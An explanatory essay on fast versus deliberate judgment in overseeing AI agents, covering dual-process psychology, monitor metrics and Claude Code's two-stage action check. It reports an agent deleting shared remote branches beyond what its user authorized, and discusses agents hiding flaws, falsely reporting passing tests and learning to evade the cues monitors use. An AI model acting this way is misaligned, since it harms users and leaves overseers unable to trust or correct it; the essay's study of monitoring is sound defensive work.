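# Intuitive Pattern Recognition and Deliberate Reasoning in the Oversight of AI Behavior

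## Two styles of judgment, and how detection is scored

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether its behavior is acceptable and intervening when it is not. The overseer, who may be a person or another automated system, can judge in two broad ways. In recognition-based judgment, the overseer reaches a verdict at once from learned patterns, with no intermediate steps that anyone could inspect. In deliberative review, the overseer works through explicit steps, such as listing the evidence and weighing rival explanations, before reaching a verdict. Psychologists have debated this distinction in human thinking since the 1970s. Engineers now build both styles into monitors, which are automated overseers that score an AI system's inputs, actions, reasoning or internal states.

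A case from programming shows the difference. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an incident adapted from the company's internal log. A user told Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands, to "clean up old branches." Branches are separate lines of work in a software project. They can be local, on the programmer's own machine, or remote, on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them.

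An engineer who glances at that command may block it because a bulk deletion on a shared server looks dangerous. Another may approve it just as quickly because cleaning up branches normally means deleting them. Reasoning step by step takes longer. The user asked for old branches to be removed but did not mention the server, and may have meant only the local copies. The command would delete everything on the server whose name matches the pattern, and the deletion would be hard to reverse. The request therefore does not cover the command, and the agent should ask first. Anthropic gives much the same grounds for blocking it. The deletion is an overeager action, a step an agent takes to help its user that goes beyond what the user authorized, and it involves no hostile intent for an overseer to notice.

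### Dual-process theory and its critics

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction between fast and slow thinking. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book, sets a photograph of an angry face beside the problem 17 × 24. A viewer sees the anger without trying and knows at once that the problem is a multiplication and that 123 cannot be the answer, but has to work to reach 408. Kahneman attributes the immediate recognition to System 1, which is automatic and nearly effortless, and the calculation to System 2, which directs attention to demanding work. Practice can make a hard task automatic, which is how a chess master finds strong moves using System 1. Kahneman warns that the two systems are "fictitious characters" and that neither is located in any one part of the brain.

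Evans and Stanovich (2013) give a stricter version in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Stanovich had helped popularize the "System" labels, but both psychologists later dropped them because they suggest exactly two mechanisms. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Type 1 processing is autonomous and does not need working memory, the small store in which a person holds items while thinking about them. Type 2 processing needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps a supposition separate from actual beliefs and works out what would follow from it. Speed, consciousness and proneness to bias typically correlate with the type of processing but are not part of the definition. On this account, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene.

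Some of Evans and Stanovich's evidence comes from logic puzzles. In one, participants judged whether "nothing addictive is cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap" together prove that some addictive things are not cigarettes. They do not, but 71% of participants accepted the argument. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. Time pressure or a memory task made people rely more on their existing beliefs and less on logic. If these conditions had only made the puzzles harder, people should have guessed at random more often, so Evans and Stanovich infer that the conditions suppressed one process and left the other running.

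They also reject the popular idea that fast thinking makes errors and slow thinking corrects them. Type 1 processing does well in what they call a benign environment, where familiar cues are informative and nobody is exploiting them. An environment becomes hostile when others work out which cues trigger the quick response and arrange them for their own benefit, as supermarkets do with floor space. Similarly, in oversight, a quick check that works on an honest mistake may fail against a system that has learned what the check responds to.

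Critics think the typology is too crude. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability have never been shown to go together, so there is no reason to sort mental processes into two types. Defenders reply that the theory needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a defining feature which correlates with nothing else predicts nothing, and they quote several of the defenders still describing Type 1 processing as fast, unconscious and effortless. Their criticism is fair. If "fast" does not imply "unreflective" or "biased", then we learn little about how an overseer's answer will go wrong from knowing that it was quick.

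De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes a different assumption, that people can reach some answers only by deliberating. In the experiments De Neys reviews, participants answer a trick question twice, first under time pressure or while doing a memory task, and then without either constraint. Those who get it right the second time were often right the first time. In one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, blocking deliberation cut accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys concedes that no fixed number of seconds marks where intuition ends, so a little deliberation may have affected the first answers. It is also unclear how people switch to slow thinking. If a conflict between the fast and slow answers triggers the switch, something must have produced the slow answer before slow thinking began. Engineers avoid this problem by setting the rule for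 switching in advance. In a cascade, a first check that takes little compute uses a score to select suspicious cases for a second check that takes more.

### A continuum instead of two systems

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond replaced the dichotomy between intuition and analysis with a continuum, on which most thinking falls between the two ends. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* quotes his definition of analysis as a "step-by-step, conscious, logically defensible process." He defined intuition as a process that somehow produces an answer without one. *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) lists what changes along the continuum. Intuition is fast and not very consistent, and it combines many cues in something like a weighted average. Its errors are mostly moderate. Analysis is slow, consistent and open to inspection,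 and its errors are few but can be very large. People tend toward intuition when a task presents many overlapping cues at once, and toward analysis when it presents a few measured quantities with a known formula.

Hammond and colleagues tested this on 21 highway engineers. Each judged the beauty, safety and traffic capacity of 40 rural roads, first from film strips, then from bar graphs, and finally by writing a formula. The engineers tended to think more analytically when the task was more analytical. An index of how analytical the task was correlated at about 0.5, on average, with an index of how analytically the engineer handled it.

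The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers were more accurate with the film or the graphs than with their own formula, and on safety 11 of 21 were. Hammond and colleagues rightly take this as proof that analysis sets no ceiling on performance, but it does not show that intuition was better. The count compares each engineer's formula with the better of two alternatives, so if all three methods were equally good, about two in three engineers would have done best with one of the alternatives. In a separate test of how the three methods ranked, formulas tended to be the most accurate, but the engineers used them last, after judging the same roads twice.

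The large errors are the more useful finding. One engineer wrote .8 instead of .08 as the weight for some factors in the safety formula, and the formula's answers then bore almost no relation to actual accident rates. Another put an extra minus sign in the capacity formula, and its answers correlated with the true capacities at −0.57. Correcting that error and a minor one raised the correlation to 0.88 and moved the engineer from worst on the task to best. A single mistake can ruin explicit step-by-step reasoning, but someone else can find the mistake, which nobody can do with a hunch.

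Evans and Stanovich reject the idea that a continuum can replace their two types. They hold that effort and care vary by degree within Type 2 processing, but that the difference between the types is sharp. For oversight, a scale is more convenient whether or not they are right, because overseers clearly differ by degree.

### People and machines on one scale

An expert's glance and a probe both belong at the quick end. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. A trained classifier that turns a message into a score is near that end, as is a language model that must answer in a single token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. A person's written review belongs at the other end, along with a reasoning monitor, a language model that writes out an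 analysis before it gives its verdict on another model's behavior. A checklist, or a verdict with one sentence of explanation, falls in the middle.

The same model can judge at different points on the scale, because the position depends on the procedure rather than the model. One example is Claude Code's automatic check, which became the default for new sessions on some subscription plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The check first asks a language model for only a yes or no on whether to block. If the answer is yes, the same model gets the same material again, with only the final instruction changed to ask for careful reasoning.

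Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, looked for such a continuum in language models. They wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a stepwise answer of about equal length, and trained versions of two small models to prefer one kind or the other. With one training method, the stepwise version of Llama 3 solved 94% of the problems in an arithmetic test and the intuitive version solved 77%. On commonsense strategy questions, the stepwise version scored 61% and the intuitive version 68%. When they mixed the two kinds of training answer in seven proportions, accuracy changed gradually. That fits a continuum, but blended training data might produce blended behavior whatever the underlying mechanism. The intuitive version also wrote full sentences, so the experiment varied the style of reasoning more than the amount of computation.

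The analogy between people and machines is loose in two places. First, a network's single pass differs from a human hunch. An expert learns to recognize patterns from years of cases, while a probe learns from whatever labeled examples its builders collected. A large network runs through dozens of layers in one pass and may carry out several hidden steps of inference there. Evans and Stanovich base their definition on working memory, and nothing in the pass corresponds neatly to it. Second, the traits on Hammond's list don't always go together in machines. Intuition in people is inconsistent, but a probe gives the same input the same score every time, while a reasoning monitor that samples its words at random can reach different verdicts on two readings of one transcript.

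Second, written reasoning may only justify a verdict already reached. Much of the evidence concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before its answer or action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that could sometimes predict whether a model would call an outside tool before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's activations to push the decision the other way, it flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often wrote reasons for the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly reports that a simple probe can predict the final answer before the reasoning begins on some reasoning tasks.

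How much written reasoning contributes to a model's answer depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a probe could predict a model's answer with how well another model could predict it from the reasoning written so far. On a broad test of mostly recalled knowledge, the probe could predict the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, almost from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began near chance and improved in step with the text, which suggests that the reasoning helped produce the answer. GPT-OSS showed the same contrast more weakly. These experiments tested models answering questions or choosing tools, not monitors judging other systems, but it is reasonable to expect the same of monitors and to trust a written analysis less when the verdict was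 easy.

Both styles are limited by what the person judging knows. In a commentary on medical diagnosis, *It is time to progress beyond the System 1 versus System 2*, Rotgans (2015) points out that quick recognition and slow analysis both draw on the doctor's knowledge. An overseer who does not know that colleagues use the remote branches will not learn it by reasoning in steps, unless one of the steps is to check.

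### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Overseers can be compared by their recall and false-positive rate. Recall is the share of bad cases that an overseer flags. The bad cases it doesn't flag are called misses, or false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Neither measure means much alone, since an overseer that flags everything has perfect recall but also wrongly flags every harmless case.

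Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A monitor that outputs only yes or no gives a single point on this plot. The area under the curve summarizes it as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

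All these measures leave out the base rate, the share of bad cases in everything the overseer sees. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises 10,089 alarms and 90 of them are real, so whoever reads the alarms will see about 111 harmless actions for each dangerous one. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

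### Telling better discrimination from a different threshold

A new monitor that raises fewer false alarms may be better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Or it may just have a higher threshold. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two possibilities with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(1%) is about −2.33. In the theory, the scores of harmless cases form one bell curve, and those of dangerous cases form a second, equally wide curve further to the right. d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and moving it changes recall and the false-positive rate but not d′.

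For the monitor in the table, d′ is 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. On the bell-curve assumption, the area under its ROC curve is 0.995, which is close to a perfect score, yet the monitor still raises 111 false alarms for every true one. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, but recall would drop to about 70%. Reducing false alarms without losing recall requires a larger d′.

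In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the one-word check alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding the reasoning stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Although recall fell, d′ rose from about 2.9 to about 3.6. Raising the first check's threshold until its false-positive rate reached 0.4% would have left a recall of about 59%, according to the formula, compared with 83% for the two stages together. So the second stage seems to have made the system somewhat better at telling overeager actions from acceptable ones, as well as more cautious about blocking.

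The comparison between the full system and the one-word check is uncertain because the miss rates rest on only 52 dangerous actions. The full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which puts its d′ between about 3.2 and 4.0. The same calculation gives 2.3 to 3.3 for the one-word check, so the two ranges slightly overlap. These d′ values also assume that scores follow bell curves. Real scores often have a long tail, and at false-positive rates well below 1% the tail determines how many alarms a monitor raises. A d′ calculated at one threshold can therefore mislead about performance at another. Where dangerous actions are rare, it is safer to measure recall directly at the false-positive rate the system will run at.

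## Field studies of expert recognition

Calculating an overseer's recall requires knowing which cases were bad. Researchers who study experts at work rarely know which decisions were bad, because they can't, for example, rerun a fire to see what would have happened under different orders. They therefore study how experts reach their decisions, and usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions of them. Their field, naturalistic decision making, took shape after about 30 of these researchers met in 1989.

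The basic method is the critical-incident interview. An expert recounts one difficult case, and the interviewer then goes back over each decision, asking what the expert noticed and what alternatives there were. Cognitive task analysis uses such interviews to find the cues that experts rely on but cannot readily name. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes its use with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not explain how. By asking about specific infants, researchers drew up a list of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The list then became a training program for new nurses. In AI oversight, written cues can go into a checklist or a monitor's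 instructions, and colleagues can dispute them.

### Fireground commanders

The best-known study in the field is Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, which the US Army commissioned. They interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of firefighting experience, about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. Most of the officers had commanded the crews at the scene. The researchers built a timeline from each account and marked a total of 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently.

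Most commanders reported weighing no options, although Klein had expected them to weigh just two under time pressure. They saw what kind of situation they were in and knew what to do, and many objected that they had not made a decision at all. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute by the commanders' estimates.

| How the officer decided | Oil pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
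|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the situation and took the usual action | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) | 18 (12%) |
| Worked out a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) | 11 (7%) |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The pumping station fire should be counted separately because it burned for almost a week and the local firefighters had never dealt with a fire like it. Officers there made fewer than half of their decisions by recognition. Lack of experience is one likely reason, but the officers also had hours to think and often decided in groups, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of inexperience.

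These percentages are less reliable than they look. Klein and colleagues call their identification of decision points "largely inferential." Officers often could not name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, or suggested an alternative themselves. Counting more of these hypothetical choices would have raised the share of decisions made by recognition. Two people usually conducted each interview and others checked the coding, but the team did not measure agreement between independent coders. To avoid leading the officers toward intuition, the interviewers sensibly looked first for signs of calculation and comparison. But officers could not report a two-second comparison they had forgotten, and 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old.

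A larger gap is that Klein and colleagues described how officers decide but did not score whether they decided well. Their sample also consisted of incidents that somebody remembered as challenging, so it would have missed a commander who wrongly took a fire for a routine one without consequence. Interviews also cannot establish whether the same officer would have done better by thinking for longer. That requires an experiment, such as the trials of slower medical diagnosis. The study is good evidence that experienced people often act without comparing options, but weak evidence about how often they are right when they do.

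### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues used the interviews to build a model they named recognition-primed decision. In this model, the commander first takes in cues, such as the color of the smoke and the type of building, along with current goals and the likely causes of what is happening. The commander matches these to a prototype, a general picture built up from many similar fires. The prototype provides expectations about what should happen next and a short queue of actions, with the most typical one first. If the match is good, the commander simply acts. If something looks off, the commander imagines carrying out the first action and looks for problems. The commander then goes ahead if the action seems workable, adjusts it if it has a small flaw, or moves to the next one in the queue if it seems likely to fail.

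During one rescue, a commander went through most of these steps in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He saw that turning her over would endanger everyone and that fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected the standard strap for the same reasons and could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. A belt could go on from behind with a single buckle, so he ordered one.

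The model therefore already includes a deliberate check. Kahneman and Klein describe it as a combination of the two systems, in which an automatic process proposes an action and a deliberate one tests it. The 81% figure is easy to misread because it covers all decisions that began with recognition and involved no comparison of options, and the coding did not separate those the commander tested in imagination from those made on sight. An unknown share of these decisions therefore included some of what would be called deliberative review in AI oversight.

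The rescue also showed the limits of checking an action by imagining it. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slid through hers and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler, but ropes had gone out of use as rescue tools and he hadn't thought of it. Imagining an action can expose a fault in it if the person thinks of the relevant detail, but it doesn't bring up options the person hasn't already thought of.

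Experts can notice that a situation violates their expectations before they can explain why. In another incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the center of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot but was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. He credited a "sixth sense." Klein and colleagues think the mismatch itself was the cue, since in the fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water went together. An overseer of an AI agent might likewise stop a session because something seems wrong, before being able to say which rule the agent is breaking. Stopping does little harm in such a case, and the overseer can look for the explanation afterward.

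### Where the patterns come from

Research on chess suggests that experts rely on a large store of familiar patterns. Kahneman and Klein trace this idea to Adriaan de Groot, who found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon described this as a perceptual skill. They estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight, and that learning them takes around 10,000 hours. Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In chess, a familiar pattern brings a good move to mind, so the master does not need to calculate every possibility.

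The firefighters' memories seemed to work in a similar way, except that individual cases had mostly blended together. Klein and colleagues expected officers to reason from particular past fires but found only three examples. In one, a commander saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers had seen so many house fires that they remembered a typical one. If this account is right, expert intuition covers roughly the kinds of cases the expert has seen. Years of reviewing people's code would help an overseer recognize an AI agent's mistakes only where they resemble the mistakes people make.

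### When a formula beats the expert

Psychologists who compared experts with formulas were far less impressed by intuition. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks informally about a case and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction. Meehl had started the argument in 1954 with a review of about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

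*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were in 6% to 16%. In one breakdown that Kahneman and Klein cite, formulas did better in 63 comparisons, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. More experienced judges did no better against the formulas. Judges did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which suggests that a vivid personal impression can distract from better evidence.

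Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgments it was based on. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, so the most likely explanation is that the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently from one patient to the next.

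None of this research compares quick judgment with slow judgment. Meehl's clinicians could take their time and consult colleagues, and they still did worse than the formulas. A probe is as quick as an expert's intuition, but it weighs the evidence by a fixed rule, so it has the formula's advantage over both hurried and careful people. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs to work, including a reliable measure of the right answer, a body of similar past cases, and conditions unlikely to change. A classifier for a common, well-labeled kind of misbehavior can meet these requirements. A classifier for deception by a model that does not exist yet has no past cases of that model to learn from, so its builders must hope that the signs found in other models will apply to it.

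### The two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman had built his career on studying the errors of intuition, and Klein on studying its successes. They spent several years trying to pin down their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuitive judgment deserves trust when two conditions are met. First, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable link to what happens next. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

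Firefighting and nursing meet both conditions fairly well, because a building about to collapse or an infant falling ill probably gives early signs, and the outcome soon follows. Stock picking fails the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting also fails, and in Philip Tetlock's long study the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players can develop real skill although they lose many hands, because good bets pay off over time.

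This explains why experienced firefighters and experienced clinicians can differ so much in the quality of their intuitions. It also explains why one person can be an expert in some tasks and a novice in others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and consider normal. In one of their examples, auditors can be skilled at checking "hard" data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Reviewing an AI agent combines the same two tasks, checking whether the work is correct and noticing whether the agent is hiding something, and success at the first is little evidence of skill at the second.

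A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the evidence is, so a few weak clues that point the same way can make someone nearly certain. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he was just as confident in the next interview. Kahneman and Klein recommend asking about the environment and the judge's history instead. They acknowledge that experts can be good at recognizing when a situation is abnormal, as the officer in the burning house did, but people have no similar ability to recognize where their own hunches come from.

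One weakness in the argument is that an environment's validity can be hard to establish independently of how well experts perform in it. Tetlock's experts failed, and Kahneman and Klein take the consistency of that failure as a sign that the task was impossible. If we call an environment regular whenever experts do well in it and irregular whenever they do badly, the first condition explains nothing. A formula that predicts well partly solves this problem, because it shows that usable cues exist even if no expert has found them. Failing to find such a formula is much weaker evidence that there are no usable cues. The feedback condition is easier to check in advance, because an organization can look up how often and how soon its reviewers learn whether they were right.

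### Kind and wicked learning environments

Experience can also make people's intuitions worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked" for environments in which people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. One of his examples, as Kahneman and Klein retell it, is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

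*Kind and Wicked* (2024), a blog post on Hogarth's idea, describes a kind environment as one with clear rules and immediate, accurate feedback, such as a board game. It includes computer science because compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run, report errors immediately. That feedback covers whether code runs, but a compiler can't check whether the user wanted the remote branches deleted. An engineer can therefore work in an environment that is kind for judging code but wicked for judging the conduct of the agent that writes it.

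A later paper by Hogarth and colleagues distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they have learned. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) applies the idea to engineering and concludes that "we must build kind systems." Machine-learning researchers call a mismatch between the two settings distribution shift. For an overseer, this means that the cases it now judges differ from those it learned from.

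### Applying the conditions to AI oversight

Kahneman and Klein did not study the supervision of AI agents, but their conditions for intuitive expertise imply that recognition should work best on misbehavior that is frequent, visible and quickly followed by consequences. A reviewer can learn within weeks to recognize the signs that an agent has run a command in the wrong folder or reported success when the tests have failed, because the damage or the failed test turns up the same day. Many overeager actions also have quick consequences. If an agent deletes a shared branch, for example, a colleague will probably complain.

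Even then, the feedback is uneven. A reviewer who approves a harmful action may hear about it, but one who blocks a harmless action usually never learns that it was harmless, because the agent takes another route and the session continues. A reviewer's sense of danger could therefore drift toward too many false alarms, with nothing to correct it unless users object to being interrupted. If users do object and less obvious damage goes unreported, it would drift toward missing real harms.

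Rare misbehavior fails the second condition simply because reviewers see so few cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. A person who reviews 200 actions a day, 250 days a year, will see about five dangerous ones a year. If those five are of different kinds, the reviewer has almost nothing to learn a pattern from. Meanwhile, the reviewer learns from the other 49,995 actions that approving is nearly always right.

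Concealed misbehavior is worse because the feedback misleads the reviewer. When an agent successfully hides a flaw, the reviewer approves the work, sees nothing go wrong, and feels that the approval was right. Each hidden flaw strengthens the reviewer's wrong intuition, much as each new typhoid case strengthened the physician's. The first condition also fails in an environment that is hostile in Evans and Stanovich's sense, because the agent can stop producing the cues that reviewers rely on.

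New models disturb both conditions at once. A reviewer may have learned that one model becomes vague when it has skipped a step, but its successor may skip steps and still describe them fluently. The old cue then stops being reliable, but the reviewer can't tell from the feeling of recognition, which stays the same. Commanders face a milder version of this problem when building materials change, but fire itself stays the same, while models are updated every few months. Some signs should remain reliable when the model changes because they depend on the action and not on the agent's manner. For example, a command that deletes files on a shared server is dangerous whichever model issues it.

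An organization can improve the feedback by planting cases with known answers among the real ones and promptly telling reviewers which they missed. This gives reviewers practice that real misbehavior is too rare to provide. The planted cases have to resemble real misbehavior, but their writers can only guess at the kinds nobody has caught yet, and poor guesses would train reviewers to recognize the tests rather than the misbehavior.

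### Loss of skill when machines take over

Skill built on practice should fade when the practice stops, and automated monitoring removes much of the practice. The closest field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

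Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centers that introduced AI to help detect adenomas during colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after it. The same 19 doctors performed all of them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less attentive without it.

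The result could have other causes, because every center adopted the AI and there was no comparison group. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A change in patients is more plausible because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. A trial of the same system had found that it raised detection by about a fifth, so either the doctors lost enough skill to cancel the AI's benefit, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it cannot show which explanation is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reasonably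 treats the Polish result as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment was no different from the initial rate.

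The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it. Their trial could also have missed a moderate effect. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish estimate for adenomas was a fall of 31%, with an interval from 11% to 47%.

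A person who reviews an AI agent's work behind an automated monitor is in the same position as the people in the Polish study, because the monitor stays on. Kahneman and Klein note that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge (automation bias), but they still favor human supervision of algorithms. When a cascade sends reviewers only the flagged cases, they get no practice on the cases the monitor misses, where their independent judgment would matter most. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions would keep them familiar with ordinary behavior, but they would hardly ever see a dangerous action, since only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged actions in the earlier example were dangerous.

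## Experiments on whether slowing down reduces expert error

Most experiments on whether experts decide better when they think for longer come from medicine, where researchers can give many doctors the same written case with a known diagnosis and vary how they work through it. Most participants are residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty.

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, has argued that most diagnostic errors begin in fast, intuitive thinking and that slower analysis can correct them, a remedy known as debiasing. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes debiasing as a process in which the doctor has to know the common biases, notice one at work, decide to intervene, and apply a strategy against it. A frequent example is availability bias, in which a doctor overrates a diagnosis because it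 comes easily to mind, perhaps after seeing it in the last patient.

Much of the support for this view comes from reviews of past mistakes. Reviewers have found faulty thinking in about three-quarters of diagnostic errors, and in one set of 100 errors they blamed missing knowledge for only about 3%. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, cite these figures but doubt the explanation. A reviewer who already knows the right diagnosis can see what went wrong in the doctor's reasoning, but not whether the doctor was hasty or had never learned that the disease can look like that.

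In *The causes of errors in clinical reasoning*, Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) conclude that both fast and slow thinking contribute to errors, and that nobody has established how often biases cause errors in practice. They add that much of the evidence for bias comes from psychology undergraduates answering questions that require no expertise.

### Telling doctors to slow down

The most direct test is to ask some doctors to hurry and others to take care. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 computer-based cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 who took part in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent longer on each case (89 seconds, against 69 for the quick group)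 but was about as accurate (45.0% correct, against 44.5%).

With about 200 residents and 20 cases each, the study would very likely have detected a gain of ten percentage points. But the two groups came from different years, so the comparison was not randomized, and 20 extra seconds is little time to deliberate. The result is good evidence that simply telling residents to be careful does not help much. It provides little evidence about whether another ten minutes or a chance to look something up would help.

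In *Diagnostic Errors*, Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022) randomly assigned 36 senior trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar, Pakistan, to either 15 or 30 minutes for ten cases and found no significant difference in errors. The groups averaged 52 and 68 seconds per case, so even the slower group took less than 12 minutes in total. The shorter limit therefore put little pressure on anyone, and 18 people per group is too few to rule out a useful effect. Khan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which severe time pressure made novices less accurate, so haste must do harm at some point.

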